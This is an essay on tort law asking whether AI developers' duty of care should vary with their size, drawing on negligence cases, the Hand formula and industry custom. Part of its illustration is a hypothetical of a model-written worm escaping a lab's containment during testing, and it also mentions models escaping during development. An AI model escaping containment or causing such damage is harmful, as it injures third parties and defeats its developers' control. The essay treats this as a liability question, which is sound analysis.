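# Should the Legal Standard of Reasonable Care for AI Safety Vary with Developer Size?

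## Reasonable care and the ways size can matter

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It is part of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, and it covers almost every risky activity, including those no legislature has named. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, AI developers owe a general duty of care to everyone their work foreseeably puts at risk. This duty applies even without an AI statute.

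A few AI developers spend billions of dollars a year on computing, while others may be two people who adapt a free model on a rented machine and sell the result. If a product from either kind of developer injures someone, a court has to decide how much care to expect, and whether to expect less of a small developer because it lacks money, staff or experience. Judges and legislators have faced versions of this question with country doctors, landowners and commuter airlines, and several American states have begun to answer it for AI.

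In a negligence case, the plaintiff (the person suing) must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff real harm. Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of conduct against which a court measures the defendant. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), which Californian judges read to juries, says the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. It omits duty because the judge decides that. The judge also formulates the standard of care, and the jury then decides whether the defendant met it, unless reasonable people could not differ on the answer.

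In one scenario imagined by van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers at an AI company test a new model's abilities by prompting it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm exploits a hole in the company's containment measures, escapes and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines were foreseeably at risk, so the company owed them a duty of care. The harm is obvious, and investigators may be able to trace the worm back to the laboratory. The harder question is whether the company breached its duty, which depends on whether its containment measures were reasonable. If a developer's size matters in negligence law, it matters mostly to that question.

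### The reasonable person

Courts measure breach against a hypothetical reasonable person, and in 1837 English judges refused to lower that standard to fit the defendant. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a landowner had built a hay rick near his boundary, close to his neighbour's two cottages. Badly stacked hay ferments and can catch fire by itself, and people warned him about it for five weeks. He had insured his stock, and he said he would chance it. He cut a kind of chimney through the rick, but it burst into flames anyway and the fire destroyed the cottages.

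His lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that he ought not to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal rejected this argument because individual judgment was as variable as the length of each person's foot, and a standard based on it would be no rule at all. The jury had to ask what caution a man of ordinary prudence would have observed.

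Lawyers call this an objective standard, meaning that it does not drop for a defendant who is less able, less experienced or poorer. *Vaughan* dealt only with ability, and it took separate cases to extend the rule to inexperience and poverty.

For inexperience the classic case is *Nettleship v Weston* (1971). An experienced driver agreed to teach a friend's wife to drive, after checking her insurance. She crashed into a lamp-post and he was hurt. The English Court of Appeal judged her by the standard of a qualified driver, although the man in the passenger seat knew perfectly well that she was a beginner. (He did not recover everything. The judges halved his damages because he shared the blame.)

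From 1986, a learner driver in Australia owed the supervising passenger only the care expected of an inexperienced driver. The High Court of Australia abandoned that rule in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), which is largely an account of why it failed. Four judges at trial and on appeal had applied the rule to the same crash, trying to separate the driver's inexperience from his carelessness, and had reached four different results. One crash is a small sample, but a court applying a standard of "the reasonable small AI developer" would face the same problem, because it would have to decide which of a start-up's failings came from being small and which came from carelessness.

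Difficulty of measurement is only one reason for an objective standard, and perhaps not the best one. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, thought it more satisfactory that the victim's loss is the same even when the person who caused it is blameless. He wrote in 1881 that a clumsy man's slips are "no less troublesome to his neighbors" for being innocent. Chief Justice Gleeson added a third reason in *Imbree*, that by choosing to drive, the driver took on both the capacity to kill or injure people and the legal responsibility that goes with it. Someone who lacks the skill for a dangerous activity can stay out of it, and taking it up anyway may itself be negligent.

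Lord Denning, one of the judges in *Nettleship*, attributed the high standard for drivers largely to the policy of the Road Traffic Acts, which require every driver to carry insurance. If insurance were the only reason for the objective standard, there would be little reason to apply it to an industry without compulsory insurance. Gleeson rejected this explanation, and I think most readers of the older cases would too, since *Vaughan* was decided long before there were motorists.

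 He thought the link ran the other way: the harm that drivers can do explains why the law makes them insure.

The law adjusts the standard of care for some people. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US tort law, compares a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. This allowance ends when the child takes up a dangerous activity that is characteristic of adults. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), a 12-year-old drove a motorboat over a fishing line, the reel broke apart, and a piece of it injured a woman's eye. Minnesota's supreme court ordered a new trial under the adult standard. It reasoned that people can't tell whether the driver of an approaching powerboat is a minor, and that even a warning usually wouldn't protect them.

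Physical disability is the other main exception. A court compares a blind pedestrian with a reasonably careful blind pedestrian, who must still take precautions, though different ones from a sighted person. Pennsylvania's supreme court denied damages in 1942 to a nearly blind salesman who fell into an open trench, because he had gone out without a cane, a guide dog or a companion. Ten years later it upheld a verdict for a blind man who had been using his cane when he fell into an open cellarway. Both men were plaintiffs, so the dispute was about whether they had taken reasonable care for their own safety.

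That makes the exceptions a poor model for a small AI developer, which mostly endangers other people. Releasing a model to strangers is closer to driving the motorboat. The people at risk cannot see how many employees the developer has, and could do little with that information anyway. But a small company does have a better argument than the owner of the hay rick had in one respect, because Tindal worried about a standard that nobody could measure, and accountants can measure revenue.

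In *Denver & Rio Grande Railroad v. Peterson*, Colorado's supreme court considered whether the standard of care should depend on a defendant's wealth. A horse-drawn cart had burned in a railway depot, and the trial judge had told the jury that it might consider how much expense a warehouse keeper could bear. The railroad, presumably the richer party, objected to this instruction, and Chief Justice Campbell (1902) disapproved of it. He wrote that the care required was "the same, whether he be rich or poor". If wealth raised the standard, he reasoned, extreme poverty would lower it almost to nothing, and no one would defend such an "uncertain and sliding rule". The court had already reversed the verdict on other grounds, so the passage is guidance for a retrial, not the basis of the decision. Still, it directly addresses whether means should matter, and its reasoning does not depend on wealth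 being hard to measure.

### The Hand formula

If the reasonable person is the same for everyone, something else has to explain why a chemical plant needs more precautions than a bakery. The best-known explanation came out of an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. The crew of a tug, the *Carroll*, adjusted the lines of a row of moored barges, and the barges soon broke adrift. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, the attendant who should have been aboard, had been away for 21 hours. If he had been there, he could have found the leak and called for help, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

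In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) wrote that whether a barge's owner was careless in leaving it unattended depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Both P and L rise when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, so the same owner may have to do more on one day than on another. The court held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had some excuse for his absence. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

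In its usual modern form, the Hand formula makes it negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose an AI developer can add a safeguard for $2 million a year that cuts its model's annual chance of causing a $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $10 million a year to $5 million. The safeguard prevents $5 million in expected harm each year and costs $2 million, so reasonable care requires it, whoever the developer is.

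If the possible loss is instead $100 million and the probabilities stay the same, the safeguard reduces expected harm from $1 million to $500,000. It still costs $2 million, so a reasonable developer may leave it out. The break-even point is a possible loss of $400 million, since 0.5% of that is $2 million. Under the same standard, a five-person start-up whose model could do $1 billion of damage must buy the safeguard, while a giant company with a low-risk product need not, because the risks differ.

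Size can still affect the calculation through B. A large company with its own security team might run a set of tests for $2 million, while a start-up would have to pay outside specialists $6 million. If the benefit is $5 million, the large company must test and the start-up, on a literal reading, need not. The reverse happens with precautions whose cost grows with the number of users, such as human review of flagged conversations. In both cases, size matters because it changes the cost of the precaution, and the developer's wealth is irrelevant.

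Being unable to afford a precaution also does not make it reasonable to go ahead without one. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a free torts casebook, gives the example of a car with failing brakes. If the owner cannot pay for the repair, the reasonable course may be not to drive. But the chapter also treats the formula as a guide to common-sense balancing, not an equation that settles cases. In its last variation on the example, where the repair is moderately expensive and failure is unlikely, people's intuitions may well shift with the owner's means. Jurors have intuitions too, so sympathy for the small defendant probably affects some verdicts whatever the judge tells them.

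The formula will be harder to apply in real AI cases. Nobody has accident statistics for an escaped computer worm, so a jury would have to rely on expert estimates and on custom, meaning what firms in the industry usually do. The formula also describes what a developer ought to spend, but a judgment-proof firm, one with too little money or insurance to pay for the harm it causes, has a financial reason to spend less.

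### What counts as size

"Size" can mean at least five things for an AI developer: revenue, staff, the computing power used to train its models, the number of its users, and what its models can do. A court can use revenue to judge what a developer can afford, and staff numbers as some indication of its expertise. The number of users and the models' capability affect how likely harm is and how far it could spread, so they bear on P and L in Hand's formula. Training compute matters mainly as a rough proxy for capability.

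It is a very rough one. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5 in 2025, and the later model used less computing power in its final training run, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Counting the experiments that led up to each model would probably reverse the order. Comparisons between companies can also mislead. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found its huge GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

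Revenue and staff also diverge as measures of size. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* records that Google DeepMind had more employees than either OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, but DeepMind is a division of Google, whose revenue comes largely from other businesses. Anyone measuring DeepMind's size must first choose between the division and the parent. The same choice arises with hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* distinguishes OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the computing power they use, from Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, whose parent companies own very large fleets of chips and allot them only a part. Revenue can also change substantially during a court case. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $5 billion in about the first seven months of 2025, and Voronoi (2026), charting Epoch AI's data, put it at about $19 billion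 by early 2026.

Of the measures of a developer's size, the capability of its models tracks the others least closely. Capabilities that first appear in the most advanced models are likely to be available within a year in open models, which anyone can download and run on a personal computer, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A two-person company that adapts such a model has almost no revenue, staff or training compute of its own, but its product may be about as capable as the best of the year before. If the company offers the product online for free, it may also have a great many users.

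### Four ways to treat size

Courts and legislators have four main options. The simplest is to apply one standard to each developer's risk, as Hand did with the barge and Campbell with the warehouse. Developers then have a reason to spend on safety in proportion to the danger they create, and gain nothing in court by staying small. But some small developers will have to give up dangerous work that they cannot afford to do safely, and people disagree about whether that is a defect. Someone who worries about a few giants controlling AI will see a barrier to competition, while someone thinking of the brakes will think the rule is working as it should.

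A lower standard for developers with fewer means would spare them that choice. Such a standard is capacity-sensitive, meaning it requires more or less of a defendant depending on its abilities or means. Supporters can argue that a precaution that would bankrupt a small firm is a heavier burden for that firm than for a large one. But Campbell's objection applies fully here, and the standard would also create a bad incentive, because a large company could move its riskiest project into a thinly funded subsidiary to have it held to the lower standard.

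Greater capacity can also raise the standard of care. Courts already expect more of people who profess a special skill, such as doctors. *Operational Agency* (2026) extends this idea to professional AI developers, arguing that they must use care that matches their superior skill or knowledge. Large laboratories would often face the higher standard because of their knowledge, not their earnings. However, this could discourage developers from learning about their models' risks, since a cautious lawyer may advise against testing for dangerous abilities if the test would raise the care a court later expects.

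The remaining option is to keep the standard of care the same for everyone and write size into a statute, as extra duties for large developers or lighter penalties for small ones. For example, a legislature can require the biggest companies to publish safety plans or report accidents without telling juries to expect less care from anyone else. Such a law needs a threshold, so the legislature has to choose how to measure size. A revenue threshold would miss the two-person company with the borrowed model, and a threshold based on the compute used in the final training run could cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

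## The T.J. Hooper: when an industry's custom is not enough

Evidence of an industry's custom can make a company's size relevant again in a negligence case, because large and small companies often follow different practices. The leading American decision on custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, which Learned Hand wrote fifteen years before he set out his formula in *Carroll Towing*.

On 7 March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on the 8th, with the weather still fair, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day they were near Atlantic City in a gale. The last barge in each line began to leak and its pumps failed. The tugs took off the crews of both barges, which sank on the 10th.

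Four other tugs with similar tows had left Virginia the same afternoon, and all four put into the breakwater on the 8th. Three of their masters testified that they had heard the forecasts that the government broadcast by radio twice a day from Arlington. Two of the three added that seeing other tugs turn in had helped them decide. The *Hooper*'s radio was practically useless, and the *Montrose* had a home-made set in poor order. Both sets belonged to the masters, not to the company that owned the tugs. The master of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have gone in if he had heard the forecast.

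The barges were in bad shape too. One had been leaking at least a foot of water a day before it left, although an expert for the barge owner's side said that more than five inches made a barge unfit for sea. The other carried too much coal. The barge owner would therefore share the loss with the tug owner only if the tug owner was also at fault, which depended on the radios.

### Two routes to the same result

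In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, found the tug owner at fault for falling below custom. A captain called by the tugs' own side testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried radios. Coxe concluded that the practice was almost universal, and that the owner therefore had a duty to supply working radios. No statute required a radio on tugs like these, but he did not think one was needed to set the standard.

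On appeal, Hand (1932) upheld the decision in *The T.J. Hooper* for nearly the opposite reason. He did not think tug owners had a general custom of supplying radios. One company did, and the rest relied on their crews, if they relied on anyone. The owner could therefore argue that it had done what most of its competitors did. Hand answered that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required."

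Hand had practical reasons for requiring a radio. A set cost little and was fairly reliable if someone maintained it. A tug towing half a mile of heavy barges can hardly manoeuvre, and the barges may sink in weather that a sturdier vessel would survive. Hand later expressed these considerations as a formula that weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and gravity of the harm.

The two judges disagreed partly because Coxe counted tugs that had a radio aboard, whoever had paid for it, while Hand counted companies that supplied one. The 90 per cent figure was one captain's estimate, and Coxe's opinion is inconsistent about that captain's own radio. It first reports that his employer had supplied the radio, then lists it among the sets that masters owned.

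Critics have since sided with Coxe on the facts. The best known is the legal scholar Richard Epstein, in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992). According to Hemel's *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016), Epstein reviewed the case record, as William Landes and Richard Posner had done before him, and concluded that at least 90 per cent of tugs on the East Coast had radios. Epstein called the opinion "a populist manifesto for the tort law". If Epstein is right, the tug industry had not lagged behind reasonable care, even though the case produced the most famous judicial statement that an industry can. The statement could still be true, but the case would be poor evidence that judges are good at identifying industries that lag.

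Hand's version of the facts is still repeated despite the criticism. In *Catastrophic Liability*, a paper on managing frontier AI risks, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) write that going without a radio was common practice at the time, and they cite Epstein's article in their account of the case.

Hand did not need his famous sentence to decide the case. He also pointed out that some tugs had radios and some did not, so the owner had no settled custom to rely on. Where some people in a trade had thought a device necessary, he wrote, the court could say that "they were right, and the others too slack". This narrower reasoning may be more useful for AI, since practice in a young industry is likely to be mixed. A plaintiff would only have to prove that the more careful developers had good reason for what they did, not that every developer was careless.

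### Custom as evidence

Later courts have mostly kept Hand's conclusion but stated it more mildly. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, as quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, following custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, but a jury may still find negligence. Under a New Mexico jury instruction on NMOneSource, compliance with an industry custom or a government standard is evidence of ordinary care, "but it is not conclusive".

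Trial judges have sometimes given custom too little weight and sometimes too much. Wiggins, writing for Iowa's supreme court, considered the case of a high school baseball player hit by a foul ball in an unprotected part of the dugout. The court found enough evidence to support the jury's verdict against the school, but held that the trial judge should have let the school present evidence of custom. In Washington state, a farm sued its power company, alleging that excessive voltage had destroyed its new irrigation equipment. The trial judge dismissed the claim for lack of evidence that the company had breached its duty, but the appeal court reversed that decision. Staab (2022) wrote that industry standards and regulations alone do not set a utility's duty of care.

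An AI developer can therefore lose even if none of its competitors runs the test it skipped. If the plaintiff shows that all of them run it, the developer may still persuade the jury that its own product didn't need it.

Landes and Posner thought custom deserved more weight than Hand gave it. They argued in 1987 that if a safety device costs much less than it is worth to customers, it is impossible to understand why the industry has not already adopted it. A barge owner, for example, should be willing to pay a little extra for a tug with a radio.

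Hemel replies that perhaps nobody knows what the device is worth. In his example, a radio costs 7 and a tug without one faces expected losses of 10. The radio will reduce those losses by either 9 or 1, with equal probability, so its expected benefit is 5 and the owner does not buy it. The owner could pay 2 for research to learn which figure is right, and buy the radio only if it is 9. But the expected cost would then be 11: 2 for the research, 3.5 for an even chance of buying the radio, and 5.5 in remaining accidents. That is more than the expected loss of 10 with no research and no radio, so the owner does neither.

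With a hundred tugs in the trade, the same research is worth 100, because it offers an even chance of saving 2 on each tug. It still costs only 2. Unfortunately each owner would prefer that somebody else paid for it, since the answer will be hard to keep secret. An industry of perfectly sensible owners can therefore go without a device worth having. After an accident, someone claiming damages of 1,000 has ample reason to pay 2 for an expert, and if the case reaches judgment the whole trade may learn the answer. (Most cases settle, which Hemel admits is a problem for his theory.)

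He also concedes that the argument weakens when a few firms dominate an industry, because a dominant firm may gain enough from the research to pay for it alone. For AI, this suggests that the largest developers' habits are better evidence of which precautions are worthwhile than the habits of start-ups, which may never have researched the question. But Hemel adds that market power is also a reason to doubt whether a dominant firm's habits are efficient.

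A larger problem with relying on an industry's custom, which custom's defenders accept, is that it may not protect people who have no dealings with the industry. Posner, by then a judge, wrote in an opinion that Hemel quotes that Hand's rule was "obviously sound" for such people. He objected to it only for customers, who can go elsewhere or insist on a lower price. The owner of the lost barges was the tugs' customer. The owners of machines damaged by an escaped computer worm would be strangers to the laboratory that made it, and competition between laboratories would give them no say in its precautions. Epstein (2008), in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, agrees that custom should not bind strangers who "lose systematically from its application". He was writing about copyright, but he stated the condition generally. People who use an AI product are in a better position than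 strangers, though someone using a free chatbot has little idea how carefully the developer tested it.

### A firm that was new to the trade

Posner (1993), *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated Transport Distributors Incorporated*, is also about a company that lacked the skills its trade required. The company ran a warehouse beside a canal in Illinois. Nearly all its cargo came by rail, and a barge arrived about once a year. The company had no maritime staff. In April 1988 a barge stayed at its dock for almost five days without anyone inspecting the ropes. The barge broke loose and hit another dock and two boats, causing about $100,000 of damage.

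By custom, the operator of a dock inspects the moorings. The warehouse company argued that the barge's owner should have done it, since the company employed nobody who was competent to do so. Posner rejected this, citing the case of the burning hay rick, and wrote that the company "gets no points for the limitations of its competence". It could have warned the barge's owner that nobody would be checking the ropes, or it could have found a crew to unload the barge sooner. (He did not think the company was necessarily the only one at fault. The barge's owner might have tied it up badly, and the trial judge's findings were too thin to settle that.)

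A small company that adapts an AI model as a sideline is in much the same position. Having no security staff does not excuse it. But it doesn't have to build a security department if it can instead hire someone for the job, warn the people relying on it, or keep the risky product on the market for less time.

### Choi's case for customary care

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) expects the ordinary negligence standard to apply to AI developers as it does to drivers. Everyone who builds models, from the unpaid hobbyist to the paid expert, would have to know what a reasonably prudent model-builder knows. Ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse, but nobody would have to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice.

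The standard could still vary with the job. Choi suggests that a court might expect the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning from someone who builds models, but only the knowledge of a high school or college graduate from someone who cleans training data. This would not help a start-up much, because building a model is the same job at a company of any size.

Choi is less confident that courts can work out what a reasonable developer does. People have long tried to define reasonable software development, and they still disagree. He sees some grounds for optimism about AI because commercial developers use similar machine-learning methods and there are not very many of them. But developers who agree on how to build a model may still disagree on how to make it safe. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US government's standards institute, lists broad aims such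 as safety and fairness, leaves the choice of thresholds to "human judgment", and acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure these things.

He therefore suggests "customary care" may be a better fit. This is the traditional exception for professions such as medicine and law, whose members are liable only if they depart from an established custom of practice. When a profession has several schools of thought, a practitioner can meet the standard by following a minority school, even one the majority strongly disagrees with.

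Suppose one developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, while another filters them out with a separate program. If competent engineers disagree about which works better, a jury has little basis for calling either developer careless, which makes deferring to custom attractive. Choi also points out that customary care differs from self-regulation. Experts would have to explain the custom in open court, which would tell outsiders something about how the industry works, and courts could still condemn practices so obviously unacceptable that no expert is necessary. To help courts identify such practices, he would like lists of the worst AI practices, like those that already exist for cybersecurity.

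However, customary care would also let an industry decide how much safety is enough, which Hand refused to allow. If every developer released models without testing whether they could help someone build a weapon, releasing them untested would be the custom. Developers would also have a reason to avoid new precautions, since a precaution becomes an obligation once enough of them adopt it. Choi's exception for obviously unacceptable practices would cover only the worst failures. On Hand's version of the facts, a tug owner who left it to the crew to supply radios did what nearly every other owner did, and few people in the trade would have found that obviously unacceptable.

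AI development also differs from the professions. A doctor has to qualify before treating anyone, whereas anyone can download an open model and start selling a product based on it. A doctor's mistakes mostly hurt the doctor's own patients, while an AI developer's may hurt people who have never heard of the developer. The exception for doctors is also weakening. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* notes that the American Law Institute finished a new restatement of malpractice law in 2024. Under it, the test is what a reasonable physician would do, and custom informs the answer but does not determine it.

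The ordinary standard already offers most of what is attractive about Choi's proposal. Under that standard, a jury can accept that there are several reasonable ways to prevent an accident without having to accept that preventing it was optional.

### Whose custom?

However much weight a court gives custom, it has to decide which companies to count. Suppose five large developers serve 95 per cent of an industry's users and pay outsiders to test their models for dangerous abilities, while 500 small developers do no such testing. Testing would be nearly universal if measured by users, but only about 1 per cent of companies would do it. Coxe and Hand faced a version of this problem with a few dozen radios, which led them to opposite conclusions about what the custom was.

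Evidence of what AI developers do can be hard to get. Kierans and colleagues describe frontier companies' practices as often highly opaque, and say that checking their safety is largely left to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire to test the finished product. They also argue that some of the danger comes earlier, because a model might escape or be stolen during development. If so, an industry that tested only finished products could be lagging in the way Hand described. If a laboratory's model wrote a worm that escaped during testing, a custom of careful checks before release would be a weak defense.

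The evidence of custom will probably also come mostly from large developers. State laws now require some of the largest to publish their safety frameworks, while small developers have no similar duty.

This creates a risk that large companies' practices will become the minimum for everyone. A large company may run an elaborate test because its model is dangerous, but also because it wants to protect its reputation or impress regulators. If a start-up's cookery assistant gives bad advice about canning and someone falls ill, the months large companies spend testing whether their models can help people make weapons are irrelevant. Hand limited his remarks to tugs with long, heavy tows, "whatever may be said as to other vessels". A judge can set a similar limit by admitting evidence of a practice only when the defendant's product poses the danger that the practice is meant to prevent. If the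 start-up's model can help someone make a weapon, the large companies' tests are highly relevant, and being small is not a defence.

The opposite risk is that small developers will use one another's neglect as an excuse. Suppose that most people who adapt open models never check whether the adapted version still refuses dangerous requests, although the check takes an afternoon. After an accident, a developer that skipped the check could truthfully say that hardly anyone in its position does it. As in The T.J. Hooper, the trade would have neglected an easy precaution, so the excuse should fail under the ordinary rule. It would have a better chance under customary care if a court accepted small developers as a separate school.

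It is harder for courts to stop the largest developers' practices from becoming everyone's minimum than to correct an industry whose customs lag. Hand's rule that an entire industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care is settled law, but a judge and jury can keep an expensive custom within its proper limits only if they understand what the precaution was for.

### Outside audits

The largest companies may soon have a shared practice that is easier to prove. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

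A promise to hire auditors is not yet a custom. But if the six keep that promise for a year or two, someone injured by another developer's model could call an auditor to testify about what the audits examine, what they cost and which problems they have found. The defendant might reply that most developers have never had an audit. On Hand's narrower reasoning, that reply would not be enough, because a jury could decide that the six were right and the others too slack.

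The plaintiff would still have to connect the missing audit to the injury. The tug owner lost partly because a master admitted that he would have taken shelter behind the breakwater if he had received a forecast. An auditor who reviews a company's internal controls might not have noticed the model flaw that caused the harm.

A signatory that skipped its audit would not automatically be negligent. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) reserves that treatment for a company that, without excuse, breaks a statute designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim, and the Accord is not a statute. Kierans and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that voluntary standards "already carry legal force", because such standards are only evidence, though they could be weighty evidence. Posner reasoned that the warehouse company, by offering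 to receive barges, had held itself out as following the custom of the trade. A public promise to hire auditors is a much clearer statement of that kind, though a stranger may find it harder to use, because the warehouse company's implied promise was to a business partner.

A signatory that passed its audit could cite the result in its defence. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power, based partly on talks with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure to liability. But a clean audit against weak minimum standards should carry little weight with a jury. The Washington court held in the power company's case that meeting the industry's standards does not settle whether a company took reasonable care.

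None of the six signatories is small. A ten-person developer could reasonably say that an audit of internal safety teams makes sense only for a company that has such a team, and for most products a court ought to agree. But if its model can do the same damage as the signatories' models, a jury may expect it to have bought something that serves the same purpose, perhaps a few days of an outside specialist's time on the one ability that makes the model dangerous. The developer could argue in its favour that no other ten-person developer had done so, but the jury could reject that evidence.

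## Country doctors: one level of skill, different facilities

Under the locality rule, American courts once required a country doctor to use only the care and skill that doctors in good standing in the same neighbourhood ordinarily used, regardless of what city doctors did. A small AI developer that wants a court to compare it only with other small developers is asking for a similar rule, so the reasons most states dropped or narrowed the locality rule are relevant.

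According to the Supreme Court of Mississippi in *Hall v. Hilbun* (1985), courts devised the rule more than a century earlier to protect rural and small-town doctors, whom they presumed to be less informed and less equipped than city doctors. This presumption was reasonable for a doctor who worked far from any teaching hospital, with few instruments and little news of medical discoveries.

The rule also meant that only a local doctor could testify about what local doctors did. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes 2013) notes the concern that plaintiffs would struggle to find doctors willing to testify against their peers. In a town with three surgeons, a patient who sued one of them needed testimony from one of the other two, who helped set the local standard and could decline to explain it to a jury.

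By the 1980s the argument that country doctors were isolated had weakened. Medical schools taught much the same courses everywhere, specialists took national examinations, and doctors read the same journals and often moved between states. Some states adopted a national standard for all doctors, and others adopted one only for specialists. Several compared a doctor with doctors in the same or similar communities, the rule closest to a standard of "the reasonable small AI developer". That rule makes expert witnesses easier to find, but it still lets a group that has fallen behind set the standard for its own members.

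### A surgeon in Pascagoula

On Saturday 20 May 1978, Glyn Hilbun, a general surgeon, operated on Terry Hall for a blocked intestine at Singing River Hospital in Pascagoula, Mississippi. The operation went well. Hilbun stayed with her in the recovery room until about ten to three, when she was awake and stable. He later went home but was on call for the weekend. The nurses' routine orders did not include phoning him if her pulse, temperature or blood pressure changed. That night she had trouble breathing. Her husband told the nurses, who said this was normal after surgery. At four in the morning her pulse was 140, but nobody called a doctor. The hospital phoned Hilbun twice that night about a patient one door down, and he did not ask about Hall. She died at about five, aged 37.

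Her husband sued and brought two specialists from Cleveland, Ohio, to testify. One, a retired surgeon, was prepared to say that Hilbun should have checked on her that evening, if only by phoning the nurse. The surgeon would have added that if Hilbun doubted the nurses, he could have left written instructions to call him when, for example, her pulse passed 110. The trial judge excluded both specialists' testimony because neither knew the standard of care in Pascagoula, but he allowed testimony from Hilbun's expert, another Cleveland doctor, who had practised in Pascagoula for three weeks. The judge then ended the case for lack of evidence. The state supreme court at first agreed, but on rehearing it withdrew its opinion and ordered a new trial.

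Justice Robertson, writing for the court, said that a doctor must have the knowledge, skill and judgment of a minimally competent doctor in the same field anywhere in the United States, but that a jury must also consider the equipment, staff and other facilities reasonably available. A doctor in rural Noxubee County, he wrote, "may hardly be faulted" for not performing a CAT scan if there is no scanner within reasonable reach. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later called this a "resource-based national standard of care".

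Robertson chose the words "minimally competent" deliberately. He warned against telling juries to look for average care, because that would imply that half of all doctors regularly commit malpractice.

Hilbun's expert had described real differences between the two hospitals. In Cleveland he'd had ten trainee doctors to help him, a regular team of operating-room nurses and a specialised intensive care unit. None of that affected what a surgeon should know about the first night after abdominal surgery, including that a pulse of 140 is a danger signal.

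Hilbun had also been "less than complimentary" about the nurses. The court held that this increased his responsibility, because a doctor who knows that his staff are weak has to give them clearer instructions. Hilbun had worked at the hospital for 16 years and knew the staff's weaknesses. Whether he had been negligent remained a question for the new trial.

### Sending the patient elsewhere

The allowance for poor facilities is limited, because a doctor must also know what larger hospitals nearby can offer. If a patient in Noxubee County needs a scan, the reasonable course may be to send the patient to Jackson. The Supreme Court of Mississippi named two considerations: whether the case is an emergency or the patient can travel without substantial risk, and whether the distant hospital is enough of an improvement to justify the trouble and expense. The court left the details to later cases.

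A country doctor may be excused for lacking a scanner, but the duty to refer patients still requires the skill to recognise who needs one. The allowance for limited facilities therefore helps the doctor most in emergencies, and when a better hospital would make little difference.

### Junior doctors in England

English judges make a similar division, although they usually discuss junior doctors rather than rural ones. The leading case is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*. As New Law Journal recounts, Martin Wilsher was born prematurely and developed retinopathy, an eye disease. The Court of Appeal considered how much care to expect from a trainee, and the House of Lords later dealt with his claim on causation.

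English law judges doctors by the post they fill, as Lord Justice Jackson explained in *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017). Inexperience does not lower the standard, as it did not for the learner driver in *Nettleship*. If a hospital gives a post to someone who lacks the skill for it, the hospital is liable.

*FB* concerned a 13-month-old girl whose parents brought her to the same hospital at about five in the morning because her eyes had been rolling. The doctor, who was 25, never found out why they had come at that hour, although the ambulance crew had. She diagnosed a respiratory infection and sent the child home. The trial judge thought that only a more experienced doctor would have probed further. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because hospital doctors at every level should be able to take a patient's history. It contrasted this with the ability to notice subtle signs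 in a physical examination, which there was evidence that doctors gain with experience.

Jackson said that judging doctors by their post works in a hospital because hospitals have a clear hierarchy. A start-up may have no senior colleague to make up for what a junior one lacks. But a start-up that leaves safety testing to its newest engineer is more like the hospital than the young doctor, because it chose who would fill the post.

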